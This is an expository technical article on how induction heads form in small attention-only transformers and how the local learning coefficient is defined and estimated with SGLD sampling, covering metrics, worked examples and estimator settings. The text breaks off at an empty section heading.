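# Induction head formation and the local learning coefficient in two-layer attention-only transformers

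## Induction heads and the abrupt change in training when they appear

An induction head is a component of a transformer language model that continues a pattern from earlier in the same text. If token A was immediately followed by token B earlier in the text and A appears again, the head raises the probability that the model gives to B. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) described these heads in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, after reverse-engineering small transformers from their weights. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) reported that the heads form abruptly, within a short window early in training. In the same window, the loss curve shows a small bump and the model becomes much better at using earlier text to predict later text.

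Olsson and colleagues called the abrupt formation of induction heads the phase change. It has become a standard test case for research on how neural networks acquire structure, because researchers understand the mechanism at the level of the weights and can identify when it forms. Some of that research uses the local learning coefficient (LLC), a number that reflects how many ways a network's weights can vary without raising its loss. Researchers have used LLC estimates to divide the training of a small two-layer model into five stages, LM1 to LM5, which include the formation of induction heads. What the LLC could add depends on what ordinary measurements already show.

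### Predicting the next token

A language model of this kind takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training compares these probabilities with the token that does come next and adjusts the weights, the model's numerical parameters, so that the right token gets a higher probability. The quantity that training lowers is the loss. At a single position it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token,

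$$\ell = -\ln p(\text{right token}),$$

and its unit is the nat. A model that gave the right token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 nats there, and a probability of one in a hundred costs 4.6 nats. The models of Olsson and colleagues had a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, so a model that spread its probability evenly would lose 11.1 nats at every position. Differences in loss translate into ratios of probability: a fall of 0.4 nats means that the right token has become about one and a half times as probable.

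A loss curve plots the average loss over many thousands of tokens against the amount of training. The average does not show that tokens late in a text are easier to predict than tokens near its start, since the model has more context to use. Olsson and colleagues call this drop in loss along the text "in-context learning". The phrase more often refers to few-shot learning, where a user puts a few worked examples of a task into the prompt and the model continues the pattern. The two are related, but the measurements below concern the drop in loss.

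### The attention-only transformer

A transformer turns each token into a vector, its embedding, which starts a running total at the token's position. Elhage and colleagues call this total the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its output to it. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the stream at each position into one score, or logit, per vocabulary token, and the model turns these logits into probabilities. Because layers only add to the stream, information from an early layer stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. The stream has hundreds of dimensions even in small models, and a head typically reads and writes only a small part of it, so the stream can carry different information in different subspaces.

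Attention heads carry information from one position to another, and nothing else in the model does. A head multiplies the stream $x_i$ at each position by three learned matrices to produce a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$. The dot product of the query at position $i$ with the key at an earlier position $j$ gives a score, and a softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one:

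$$A_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_{j \le i}\left(q_i \cdot k_j\right).$$

The head then adds $W_O \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$ to the stream at position $i$. The product $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$ determines where the head attends, and $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$ determines what it moves from there. Elhage and colleagues call the corresponding computations the QK circuit and the OV circuit, and much of their analysis relies on being able to study them separately.

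Full-sized transformers alternate attention layers with feed-forward layers, or MLPs. Attention-only transformers have no MLPs. Elhage and colleagues chose this simplification because they had had much less success in understanding MLPs, which they acknowledged as a major weakness of their work. Leaving out the MLPs allows an almost complete account of the output. Apart from a normalisation step, the logits are the sum of one contribution from each head and one from the direct path between the embedding and the unembedding. The direct path uses only the current token, so it can only contribute statistics about pairs of adjacent tokens, or bigrams. Everything the model gets from earlier text must come through the heads.

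### The circuit on one example

Olsson and colleagues often illustrate their results with the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*. Their tokeniser splits the surname "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley". If the text has contained "Mr Dursley" once and has now reached "Mr D", the model can predict "urs" using two heads in different layers, which together make up the induction circuit.

The earlier of the two heads is a previous-token head. At every position, it attends to the token immediately before and copies that token's identity into the residual stream, in a separate subspace from the position's own token. The stream at each position then holds the identities of both tokens.

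| Position | Token at this position | Added by the previous-token head |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mr | (nothing before it) |
| 2 | D | preceded by "Mr" |
| 3 | urs | preceded by "D" |
| 4 | ley | preceded by "urs" |
| … | … | … |
| 40 | Mr | preceded by whatever stood at 39 |
| 41 | D | preceded by "Mr" |

The induction head sits in the later layer. At position 41, its query encodes the current token, "D". Its keys read the subspace in the last column, so each encodes the preceding token rather than the token at its own position. The key at position 3 encodes "preceded by D", which matches the query, and the head puts most of its attention there. The OV circuit then reads the token at position 3, "urs", and adds a vector to the residual stream at position 41 that raises the logit of "urs", so the model predicts the right continuation.

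Elhage and colleagues call the use of an earlier head's output in a later head's keys K-composition. (An earlier head can also feed a later head's queries or values, which gives Q-composition and V-composition.) In a two-layer model one can write out the attention score that results. Let $W_E$ be the embedding matrix and $t_i$ the token at position $i$. If the earlier head attends perfectly to the previous token, then the part of the induction head's score that comes from K-composition is

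$$s(i,j) = W[t_i,\, t_{j-1}], \qquad W = W_E^\top\, W_{QK}^{\text{ind}}\, W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\, W_E .$$

$W$ has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. If its diagonal entries are large compared with the rest, the score at position $j$ is high whenever the token at position $j-1$ equals the current token. Olsson and colleagues check for this property using the eigenvalues of $W$, since mostly positive eigenvalues are a sign that the matrix matches tokens with themselves. The score does not depend on the token at position $j$, which matters only in the OV circuit, where it alone determines what the head copies.

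This procedure does not depend on which tokens A and B are. An induction head will therefore continue a repeated sequence of random tokens even if that sequence never occurred in the training data, and tests for induction heads rely on this.

Other circuits can produce the same behaviour. Olsson and colleagues found evidence of one in GPT-2 that uses Q-composition. An earlier head finds the previous occurrence of the current token and copies its position to the current token, and the induction head's query shifts that position forward by one. Their own models could not use this circuit because those models kept positional information out of the residual stream.

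A standard one-layer model has no such circuit. When its heads compute their attention scores, the stream at position 3 contains "urs" but no information about the token before it, so the heads can't distinguish "urs" after "D" from "urs" after anything else. The score can depend on $t_i$ and $t_j$, and on their positions, but never on $t_{j-1}$. Elhage and colleagues showed that a single layer can learn a large table of skip-trigrams. Each entry raises the probability of a particular next token when the current token is a certain token and another specific token occurred earlier. Much of this table is copying, and ten of the twelve heads in one of their one-layer models copied the tokens they attended to. Some entries even resemble induction. A tokeniser may keep " Ralph" whole after a space and split it into "R" and "alph" elsewhere, and the model can learn to complete "R" with "alph" if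 " Ralph" has already occurred. But the table covers only combinations that were common enough in training, so it doesn't help with a surname the model has never seen. A second layer whose heads didn't use the first layer's output would only add entries to the table.

This limit applies to models of ordinary width. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) cites a theoretical result that a single layer can perform the task if the model's hidden dimension grows exponentially.

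### Four measures

Researchers follow the circuit through training with a small set of scores, which they compute on saved copies of the model, or checkpoints.

The in-context learning score concerns the model as a whole. Olsson and colleagues define it as

$$\text{ICL} = L_{500} - L_{50},$$

where $L_n$ is the average loss at the $n$th token of the text. A more negative score means that the model gains more from the extra 450 tokens. They picked the two positions somewhat arbitrarily, within texts of 512 tokens, and checked that other choices led to the same conclusions. As a difference between two losses, the score can improve for unwelcome reasons. When Olsson and colleagues removed heads that were not induction heads from their small models, the in-context learning score usually got better. Their explanation is that the damage spoils ordinary prediction and leaves more tokens for which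 copying from the context is the only help.

The previous-token score measures how closely a head resembles the first half of the circuit. It is the average attention from each token to the one before it, on a passage of $n$ tokens of ordinary text:

$$\text{PT} = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} A_{i,\,i-1}.$$

The prefix-matching score does the same for the second half. One takes a sequence of random tokens, repeats it, and measures how much attention the head gives to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence. For a sequence of length $n$ shown twice, Aoyama and colleagues write

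$$\text{PM} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=n+1}^{2n} A_{i,\; i-(n-1)}.$$

At position $n+1$, where the sequence starts again, the formula gives position 2, where an induction head should attend. Aoyama and colleagues use $n = 50$ where the context allows. At that length, a head that attended evenly to all earlier positions would score about 0.014, and a perfect induction head would score 1. Olsson and colleagues used 25 random tokens repeated four times. Random tokens matter because on real text a head could attend to a plausible next token without detecting any repetition.

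"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" defines an induction head as one that both attends to the right place and raises the logit of the token it attends to. The second condition matters in practice because a few heads in the paper's models with more than 16 layers matched prefixes well but lowered the probability of the token they found.

The K-composition score works on weights alone and needs no text. For an earlier head $a$ and a later head $b$ it is

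$$K(a,b) = \frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{b}\, W_{OV}^{a} \rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{b} \rVert_F\; \lVert W_{OV}^{a} \rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score lies between 0 and 1 and rises as the keys of $b$ read more of the subspace that $a$ writes to. Two unrelated matrices do not score zero. In a stream with $d$ dimensions the chance level is about $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.036 for $d = 768$, so a raw value means little without that comparison. A high score also leaves open what the earlier head does, and one needs the previous-token score beside it to conclude that the pair forms an induction circuit.

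Olsson and colleagues computed the matrix $W$ from the previous section for every earlier head, weighted each matrix by that head's previous-token score, added them up and took the trace, which equals the sum of the eigenvalues. In their small attention-only models, this trace, computed almost entirely from the weights, correlated well with the prefix-matching score, which is measured from behaviour on random text.

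### What changed during the phase change

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers, with a single training run for each. The main series consisted of small models with one to six layers, half of them attention-only and half with MLPs. Each had a 768-dimensional residual stream and 12 heads per layer, and was trained for 10,000 steps on about 10 billion tokens, with 200 checkpoints saved. A second series ranged from 13 million to 13 billion parameters but had only 14 or 15 checkpoints per model. The researchers also trained the small models again on a different dataset containing only internet books.

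In every model with more than one layer, several measurements changed during the same stretch of training. The in-context learning score went from less than 0.15 nats in magnitude to about −0.4 nats and stayed there. Before this window, loss stopped improving at around the 50th token of a text, but afterward it kept falling well beyond that point. The prefix-matching scores of a few heads also rose sharply during the window. In the attention-only models, these heads were always in the last layer. The one-layer model showed neither the shift in in-context learning nor the rise in prefix-matching scores.

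When induction heads formed, the loss fell more steeply for a while than just before or after. This is called a bump in the loss curve, although the loss did not rise. It was the only place in training where the curve departed from its usual steadily flattening shape, and for small models it was also where the curve first separated from that of the one-layer model. A change in behaviour has to be very widespread to be visible in a loss averaged over so many tokens. Olsson and colleagues remark that the effect of learning arithmetic, for instance, would be microscopic on the same curve.

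They then examined the loss on individual tokens instead of the average. For each checkpoint, they recorded the losses on the same 10,000 tokens as a vector, and used principal component analysis to find the two directions in which these vectors varied most. Plotted along those two directions, each model's path through training turned sharply during the window, again except for the one-layer model.

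Near the end of the *Harry Potter* paragraph, the name "The Dursleys" has already occurred, and the loss on its last token, "leys", dropped sharply in the window. The loss on "Mrs Potter" rose, because "Dursley" had followed both earlier instances of "Mrs" and after the phase change the model predicted "D" again. This error is good evidence of induction, since general improvement would not explain why the model got worse exactly where the text departs from its earlier pattern. Olsson and colleagues caution that a single passage is an anecdote, so they also ran a test on the full set of 10,000 tokens. They removed one head at a time and compared the resulting change in losses with the change across the window. Removing an induction head moved the losses in the opposite direction, as though it partly undid the phase change.

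The same removals suggested that induction heads produced almost all of the in-context learning score in the small attention-only models, from the start of the window to the end of training. However, the researchers removed each head's output while keeping every later head's attention pattern unchanged. A previous-token head contributes to induction by shaping a later head's attention pattern, so this method tends to make it look unimportant.

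### How firm the coincidence is

Olsson and colleagues' main argument places the window in which induction heads form at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, which for the large models is perhaps 1 or 2 per cent of the way through training. Their description of the small models places it at 1 to 3 billion. Either range overlaps or comes close to a change in the training schedule, which raised the learning rate over the first 1.5 billion tokens and cut weight decay, a penalty on large weights, at about 5 billion. Olsson and colleagues regard both changes as unrelated to the formation of induction heads. The one-layer models support this view, since they went through the same schedule without a bump in the loss curve.

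The window's edges depend on a single measure, because the researchers chose them from the derivative of the in-context learning score and then marked the same band on the other plots. The other curves' agreement with that band is still a finding. In the large models, which have about 15 checkpoints across all of training, two curves can seem to move together merely because few points separate them.

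Olsson and colleagues themselves raise the hardest objection to a causal reading. The model may be learning to compose layers in general during the window, with induction heads as one result among several. Other composed mechanisms, which nobody was measuring, could then account for part of the gain in context use. They tested the link by altering the architecture so that a single layer could form induction heads. For attention-only models, the removals are strong evidence that induction heads produce most of the in-context learning. For models with MLPs, Olsson and colleagues call the same evidence only suggestive, because removing a head may also disturb the MLPs that read from it.

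A model can keep changing after the window while its in-context learning score stays flat. The score settled at about 0.4 nats both in a two-layer model and in one with 13 billion parameters, although the large model predicts better at every position. The large model gains most of its lead within the first ten tokens and then improves along the text by about as much as the small one, so the difference that the score measures is about the same in both.

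### A replication in two-layer models

In a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reported that his group had found induction heads appearing reliably in two-layer attention-only transformers. Previous-token heads formed in the first layer and induction heads in the second, often one of each.

Their test of the mechanism was stricter than removal. They replaced a head's attention scores with an idealised pattern that follows the textbook description exactly, and they compared the loss of the altered model with the loss of a model that lacked the head altogether:

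$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{head removed}} - L_{\text{idealised}}}{L_{\text{head removed}} - L_{\text{original}}}.$$

Replacing the previous-token head's attention pattern with exact attention to the preceding token eliminated 99 per cent of the increase in loss caused by removing the head. If removing the head had raised the loss by 0.1 nats, using the ideal pattern would have raised it by 0.001. The standard description of this head is therefore nearly complete.

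The induction head did not fit its description as well. The idealised pattern attended to exact repetitions of the form A B … A and to the first token of the text, where attention goes by default when there is nothing to match. This recovered about 65 per cent of the head's effect on the loss. Letting the pattern also match on two tokens, so that A B C … A B led to C, recovered a further 10 per cent. Some of the remaining quarter or so may come from looser matches, as Olsson and colleagues had noted that many induction heads match approximately over several preceding tokens.

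The weights were consistent with K-composition. The previous-token head's OV matrix copied token identity into a new subspace, and the induction head's QK matrix mapped it back to the ordinary token embedding. Scherlis's brief comment does not report the number of models or any training curves, so it supports the description of the finished circuit but provides little evidence about how suddenly the circuit forms.

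### How general the abruptness is

Olsson and colleagues chose the term "phase change" for an abrupt change in behaviour that appears both in curves for the whole model and in single heads, and they tentatively compared it to melting ice. They used the term to describe the shape of measured curves. Later work has found that this shape is common but depends on how one trains the model and what one plots.

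Aoyama and colleagues trained two-layer models of the GPT-2 design, MLPs included, on a billion tokens of English web text under many different settings. For each run they fitted a line with several straight segments to the best prefix-matching score, took the first bend as the moment of emergence and read the steepness from the slope that followed. The moment depended on the batch size $B$, the number of texts in each update of the weights, and on the context size $C$, the number of tokens in each text. Across their runs and a set of existing models, with between 50 million and 7 billion parameters, the number of updates before emergence followed

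$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\, C^{0.62}},$$

and model size made no significant difference. For 16 texts of 1,024 tokens the formula gives about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. For 512 such texts it gives about 780 updates, which amount to some 410 million tokens. A bigger batch thus brings induction heads sooner by one count and later by the other, and a date such as "2.5 to 5 billion tokens" belongs to a particular recipe. The correlation between predicted and observed numbers of tokens was 0.986. Repeat runs with three random seeds gave similar dates, a check that the single runs of 2022 lacked.

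The rise was also less steep with smaller contexts, and no induction heads formed with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer. When the researchers held batch and context size fixed and changed only how many training passages contained a repeated pair of tokens, the slope changed but the timing did not. Models trained on text with little repetition learn induction slowly or not at all. These results are for natural text. In another comment printed with the 2022 paper, Tom Lieberum of the University of Amsterdam reported that models easily learned induction on synthetic data with a context of four tokens, which he took to mean that the minimum context length depends on the data. The two findings are consistent if learning induction depends on how often it improves the model's predictions.

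The choice of metric also affects how sharp the change appears. Aoyama and colleagues also measured how often the model's top prediction on repeated random tokens was correct, and this accuracy jumped slightly later than the prefix-matching score. Accuracy counts only the top-ranked token, so a model can raise the correct token from last place to second among 50,257 without changing its accuracy. Some researchers have argued that many sudden abilities of language models are artefacts of metrics like this one. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) conclude that metric choice explains some reported cases and not others, since sharp changes also occur in continuous measures. Loss, the in-context learning score and the prefix-matching score are all continuous, so this argument does not explain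 the phase change.

It is less clear that anything inside the model changes abruptly. Barez and colleagues report that in controlled settings many heads acquired induction-like behaviour gradually, and the sharp change appeared only in the sum of their contributions. They therefore use "phase transition" for a qualitative shift, without assuming that behaviour and mechanism change together or that either jumps. In the small models of 2022, the prefix-matching scores of single heads did rise steeply, but the rise took a number of checkpoints. These were 50 steps, or about 50 million tokens, apart, so the measurements do not exclude a smooth rise between them.

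These measurements record what the model predicts or where its heads attend, except for the two composition scores, which compare particular weight matrices. None describes the region of weight space around the trained model. Olsson and colleagues mentioned this subject once, in a passage on related work. They thought the phase change must correspond to "some very large feature in the loss landscape", the surface that gives the loss for every setting of the weights, but called their thoughts on the connection superficial. They did not measure this feature, and the loss curve could not have shown it, because the curve gives only the height of the surface at one point per training step, without its shape nearby.

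## The local learning coefficient and how it is estimated

The local learning coefficient describes the loss surface around a particular setting of a model's weights. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models, such as neural networks, in which many different weights produce the same predictions. Watanabe's original coefficient applies to a whole model. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) defined a local version for a single point in weight space and introduced an estimator for it that runs on large networks. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applied the estimator to checkpoints of a two-layer attention-only transformer with around 3 million parameters. The stages LM1 to LM5 come from that paper.

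### A definition by volume

Let $w^*$ be a local minimum of the loss $L$, where $L$ is the average over all the text that the data source could produce. Choose a small ball around $w^*$ in which no weights have a lower loss than $w^*$ itself. For a threshold $\epsilon$, the weights in the ball whose loss exceeds $L(w^*)$ by less than $\epsilon$ form a region with volume $V(\epsilon)$. The region shrinks as the threshold falls towards zero, and Watanabe found the form that this shrinking takes:

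$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\left(\ln \tfrac{1}{\epsilon}\right)^{m-1}.$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the LLC, $c$ is a positive constant, and $m$ is a positive integer called the local multiplicity. In most simple cases $m = 1$, so the formula is a power law and halving the threshold divides the volume by $2^\lambda$. Lau and colleagues also interpret $\lambda$ as the number of extra bits needed to halve an error that is already small, since it takes more bits to specify a smaller region.

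A low LLC therefore means that the volume shrinks slowly, so many nearby weights do almost as well as $w^*$, which is to say that $w^*$ is highly degenerate.

### Exact cases

With a single weight and the minimum at zero, the volume is a length. If $L = w^2$, the condition $w^2 < \epsilon$ means $|w| < \epsilon^{1/2}$, so the length is $2\epsilon^{1/2}$ and $\lambda = 1/2$. If $L = w^4$, the length is $2\epsilon^{1/4}$ and $\lambda = 1/4$. If the loss does not depend on $w$, every weight in the ball satisfies the condition for any $\epsilon$, so $\lambda = 0$. The table gives the lengths when the ball runs from −1 to 1.

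| Loss | Length at ε = 0.01 | Length at ε = 0.0001 | Shrinks by a factor of | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $w^2$ | 0.20 | 0.02 | 10 | 1/2 |
| $w^4$ | 0.63 | 0.20 | 3.2 | 1/4 |
| constant | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

When the loss is a sum of terms in separate weights, the exponents add. For $L = w_1^2 + w_2^2$, the region is a disc of radius $\epsilon^{1/2}$ and area $\pi\epsilon$, so $\lambda = 1$. For $L = w_1^4 + w_2^4$, the region's width in each direction scales with $\epsilon^{1/4}$, so its area scales with $\epsilon^{1/2}$ and $\lambda = 1/2$. Adding a third weight that does not affect the loss changes neither value. Hoogland and colleagues give the example $w_1^2 + w_2^4 + w_3^4$, which depends on all three weights but has $\lambda = \tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac14 = 1$, the same as $w_1^2 + w_2^2$ with an unused third weight.

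Products behave differently, and they matter more for neural networks, where the output of one layer is multiplied by the weights of the next. Take $L = w_1^2 w_2^4$ on the square from −1 to 1. A point qualifies if $|w_1| < \epsilon^{1/2}/w_2^2$. When $|w_2|$ is below $\epsilon^{1/4}$ the right-hand side exceeds 1, so every $w_1$ qualifies. Adding the two parts gives

$$V(\epsilon) = 4\left[\epsilon^{1/4} + \int_{\epsilon^{1/4}}^{1} \frac{\epsilon^{1/2}}{w_2^2}\,dw_2\right] = 8\epsilon^{1/4} - 4\epsilon^{1/2}.$$

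For small $\epsilon$ the first term dominates, so $\lambda = 1/4$. In a product, only the more degenerate factor determines $\lambda$. The sum $w_1^2 + w_2^4$, by contrast, has $\lambda = 3/4$.

When the factors tie, the logarithm in the definition appears. The same calculation for $L = w_1^2 w_2^2$ gives $V(\epsilon) = 4\epsilon^{1/2} + 2\epsilon^{1/2}\ln(1/\epsilon)$, so $\lambda = 1/2$ and $m = 2$. Up to a constant factor, this is the loss of a very small network that multiplies its input by $w_1$ and the result by $w_2$, where the correct output is always zero. The two weights contribute only $1/2$ because setting either to zero leaves the other free.

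### Curvature, Hessian rank and parameter count

Hoogland and colleagues advise against picturing the LLC as the width of a valley. The valley of $L = 100w^2$ is much steeper than that of $w^2$, and its length is ten times smaller at every threshold, but it still shrinks in proportion to $\epsilon^{1/2}$, so curvature changes the constant $c$ but not the exponent.

This also makes the LLC independent of the units of the weights. Writing $w = 10u$ turns $w^2$ into $100u^2$, which is the same model with a different curvature. Lau and colleagues proved that the LLC stays the same under any smooth change of variables with a smooth inverse. Measures of sharpness based on second derivatives do not have this property.

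The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, is the usual tool for describing a minimum. Its trace is the total curvature across all directions, and its rank is the number of directions with nonzero curvature. The next table compares the trace and rank with the LLC for losses with two weights and a minimum at the origin.

| Loss | Hessian trace | Hessian rank | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
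| $w_1^2 + w_2^2$ | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| $100w_1^2 + 100w_2^2$ | 400 | 2 | 1 |
| $w_1^2 + w_2^4$ | 2 | 1 | 3/4 |
| $w_1^2$ | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| $w_1^4 + w_2^4$ | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| $w_1^2 w_2^4$ | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |

The trace differs between the first two rows, although their LLC is the same. Neither the trace nor the rank distinguishes the third row from the fourth, or the fifth from the sixth, because a fourth power and a constant both have zero second derivative at the minimum. Some earlier work measured flatness by the logarithm of the Hessian's determinant. Lau and colleagues point out that this is undefined for neural networks, since a single direction without curvature makes the determinant zero.

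Each loss in the table has two weights, and the largest LLC among them is 1, half the number of weights. Classical statistics deals with models whose loss is quadratic in every direction around the minimum, where $\lambda = d/2$ for $d$ parameters. The LLC can therefore be treated as an effective parameter count, but unlike a raw count, it depends on the data and varies from one point in weight space to another. It can also fall as the raw count rises. Lau and colleagues computed the learning coefficient for many randomly drawn deep linear networks, which multiply their input by one weight matrix after another with nothing in between, and found that it decreased with depth.

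Barez and colleagues describe the LLC as a measure of effective local complexity, and it is easy to read too much into the last word. Lau and colleagues constructed a case to show the limits of the term. Their model has one weight between 0 and 1 and computes

$$f(x,w) = w^8 f_1(x) + (1-w^8) f_2(x),$$

where $f_1$ is a simple function such as the identity and $f_2$ is a random lookup table. If the truth is $f_2$, the best weight is $w = 0$, the squared error near it grows like $w^{16}$, and $\lambda = 1/16$. If the truth is $f_1$, the best weight is $w = 1$, the squared error grows like $(1-w)^2$, and $\lambda = 1/2$. The simple function has the higher LLC because this particular model has to set its weight more precisely to produce it. A rise in the LLC during training means that the current weights are harder to specify within that architecture. It is no direct evidence that the model has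 learned a more complicated rule.

### From volume to an average loss

In 3 million dimensions $V(\epsilon)$ is out of reach of any direct measurement. The estimator relies on a link between the volume and the average loss of weights drawn at random near $w^*$. Write $K = L(w) - L(w^*)$ for the excess loss, and suppose that weights are drawn with a probability proportional to $e^{-n\beta K}$. Here $n$ is the number of samples in the dataset, and $\beta$ is the inverse temperature, which sets how strongly the draw favours low loss. If the volume follows $c\epsilon^\lambda$, the volume of weights with an excess loss between $K$ and $K + dK$ is $c\lambda K^{\lambda-1}dK$. The average excess loss is then

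$$\mathbb{E}[K] = \frac{\int_0^\infty K\cdot K^{\lambda-1}e^{-n\beta K}\,dK}{\int_0^\infty K^{\lambda-1}e^{-n\beta K}\,dK} = \frac{\lambda}{n\beta}.$$

Multiplying by $n\beta$ gives back $\lambda$. Lau and colleagues reach the same formula by a longer route, through a Bayesian quantity called the free energy, and define the estimator as

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\big(\bar L - L_n(w^*)\big),$$

where $L_n$ is the loss on the $n$ samples and $\bar L$ is the average of that loss over all the weights drawn. If random movement near $w^*$ costs little loss, the estimate is low.

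The samples have to stay near $w^*$, and a hard boundary around a ball is awkward to enforce. Lau and colleagues replace it with a penalty on distance, so that the weights follow the distribution

$$p(w) \propto \exp\left\{-n\beta L_n(w) - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w - w^*\rVert^2\right\}.$$

The constant $\gamma$ is the localisation strength. With this replacement, Lau and colleagues can show that the average under the penalised distribution recovers some coefficient, but they only conjecture that this coefficient equals the LLC. They expect the conjecture to hold under conditions on $\gamma$ that nobody has yet worked out, and their experiments were consistent with it.

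### The sampler

To draw from this distribution, Lau and colleagues use stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). It starts at $w^*$ and repeats the step

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \frac{\eta}{2}\Big[n\beta\,\nabla L_{\text{batch}}(w_t) + \gamma\,(w_t - w^*)\Big] + \text{noise},$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and the noise is Gaussian with variance $\eta$ in every weight. The gradient pushes the weights towards lower loss, the second term pulls them back towards the checkpoint, and the noise keeps them moving. A run of such steps is a chain. Each step needs the gradient on one small batch only, which costs about as much as an ordinary training step. The forward pass that yields the gradient also yields the loss on the batch, and the estimator averages those batch losses to save further computation.

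As a made-up example, suppose that a checkpoint has a loss of 4.0 nats, that $n\beta$ is 21.7, and that a chain records losses of 5.1, 5.4, 5.2, 5.5 and 5.3. Their average is 5.3, which is 1.3 above the checkpoint's loss, so the estimated coefficient is $21.7 \times 1.3 = 28.2$. At a later checkpoint the loss is 3.6 and the sampled losses average 5.1, so the difference is 1.5 and the estimate is 32.6. The model has improved, but its loss has also become more sensitive to random changes in the weights, which a loss curve would not show.

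### Settings for the two-layer language model

Hoogland and colleagues used the following settings for the two-layer model.

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Chains per checkpoint | 20 |
| Steps per chain | 200, with the loss recorded at each |
| Batch size $m$ | 100 |
| Step size $\eta$ | 0.001 |
| Localisation strength $\gamma$ | 100 |
| $n\beta$ | 21.7 |

Each estimate thus uses 4,000 recorded losses. Hoogland and colleagues give $\gamma = 100$ in their text, although a table in one version of the paper lists 200 for the two-layer model. The estimates for all checkpoints took about 200 hours on a single A100 GPU.

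Lau and colleagues originally set $\beta = 1/\ln n$, which makes $n\beta$ about 72,000 for a dataset of a million samples. A multiplier this large requires a tiny step size to keep the chain stable. The gradient then dominates the injected noise, and the chain needs larger batches and many more steps to explore its surroundings. Hoogland and colleagues replace the dataset size with the batch size of 100, which gives $\beta = 1/\ln 100 = 0.217$ and a multiplier of $100/\ln 100 = 21.7$.

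In the ideal case, the choice of $\beta$ does not affect the estimate, because it cancels in the derivation above. It does affect how far the loss rises during sampling. At an LLC of 20, the average excess loss would be 0.0003 nats with a multiplier of 72,000 and 0.9 nats with a multiplier of 21.7. The definition concerns thresholds close to zero, so the estimates for the language model describe the landscape on a much coarser scale.

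Choosing $\gamma$ involves a compromise. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) states the aim as sampling a region large enough to capture the volume of the minimum and small enough to leave out its neighbours. Hoogland and colleagues recommend the smallest $\gamma$ that still prevents the chain from escaping. Its effect on the estimate is easy to calculate for a direction in which the loss is $\tfrac12 h w^2$. Under the penalised distribution the variance of $w$ is $1/(n\beta h + \gamma)$, and the direction contributes

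$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{n\beta h}{n\beta h + \gamma}$$

to the estimate. The exact LLC counts such a direction as $1/2$ whatever its curvature. The estimator comes close to $1/2$ only when $n\beta h$ is much larger than $\gamma$. With the settings in the table the contribution is half of what it should be at $h = 100/21.7 = 4.6$, and gently curved directions hardly count. The estimate is therefore sensitive to curvature, even though the quantity it estimates is not.

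A strong pull also shortens the chain needed. In a direction where the loss is flat, the pull removes about 5 per cent of the displacement per step, so the weight settles within a few tens of steps, typically about 0.1 from its starting value. With $\gamma = 1$ and the same step size, settling would take thousands of steps. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025), which proposes a rival measure of local volume, criticises SGLD estimators for needing many epochs (full passes through the data) to reach equilibrium. A chain of 200 steps with batches of 100 uses 20,000 texts, a small fraction of one pass through the million lines that Hoogland and colleagues set aside for sampling. Their chains can be this short largely because they explore a small neighbourhood.

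### How the estimate goes wrong

If the step size or the gradient term is too large, the chain becomes numerically unstable and the estimate diverges. Lau and colleagues regard the step size as the most important setting and recommend checking it with a diagnostic from a related sampler that needs more compute. That sampler accepts or rejects every proposed step, and the probability of acceptance falls as the numerical error grows. Lau and colleagues calculate this probability for some of the SGLD steps, without rejecting any, and tune the step size until the average probability is between 0.90 and 0.95.

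If the step size is too small or there are too few steps, the chain stops before it has settled. The loss climbs from its value at the checkpoint, so an average that includes the climb is too low. Lau and colleagues warn that even a slow upward slope in the recorded losses can mean a serious underestimate. In their experiments they discarded the first 90 per cent of each chain as burn-in. Hoogland and colleagues list no burn-in for the language model, although they dropped the first 1,000 of 5,000 steps for a second model, a transformer that solves linear regression from examples in its context. Including the climb biases the language model's estimates downwards, but this has little effect on the shape of the curve if the bias is similar at all checkpoints.

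When the localisation is too weak, the chain can escape to a region of lower loss than the checkpoint, and the estimate may turn negative. In the made-up example above, a chain that drifted to an average loss of 3.9 would give $21.7 \times (3.9 - 4.0) = -2.2$, but a true LLC is never negative. A larger $\gamma$ prevents this. However, Lau and colleagues caution that too large a $\gamma$ overwhelms the gradient, so the samples reflect the penalty more than the loss surface. They recommend values between 1 and 10 in difficult cases, well below the 100 that the language model required.

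Hoogland and colleagues look for all three problems by plotting the running estimate along each chain. In a good chain, the estimate rises and then levels off. They choose their settings by a search at the final checkpoint and then test them on earlier checkpoints, where settings that work at the end of training can make chains diverge. They restart the random number generator at each checkpoint, so every estimate uses the same batches and the same noise. This smooths the curve without changing its overall shape, and makes neighbouring checkpoints easier to compare.

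### Why only relative values count

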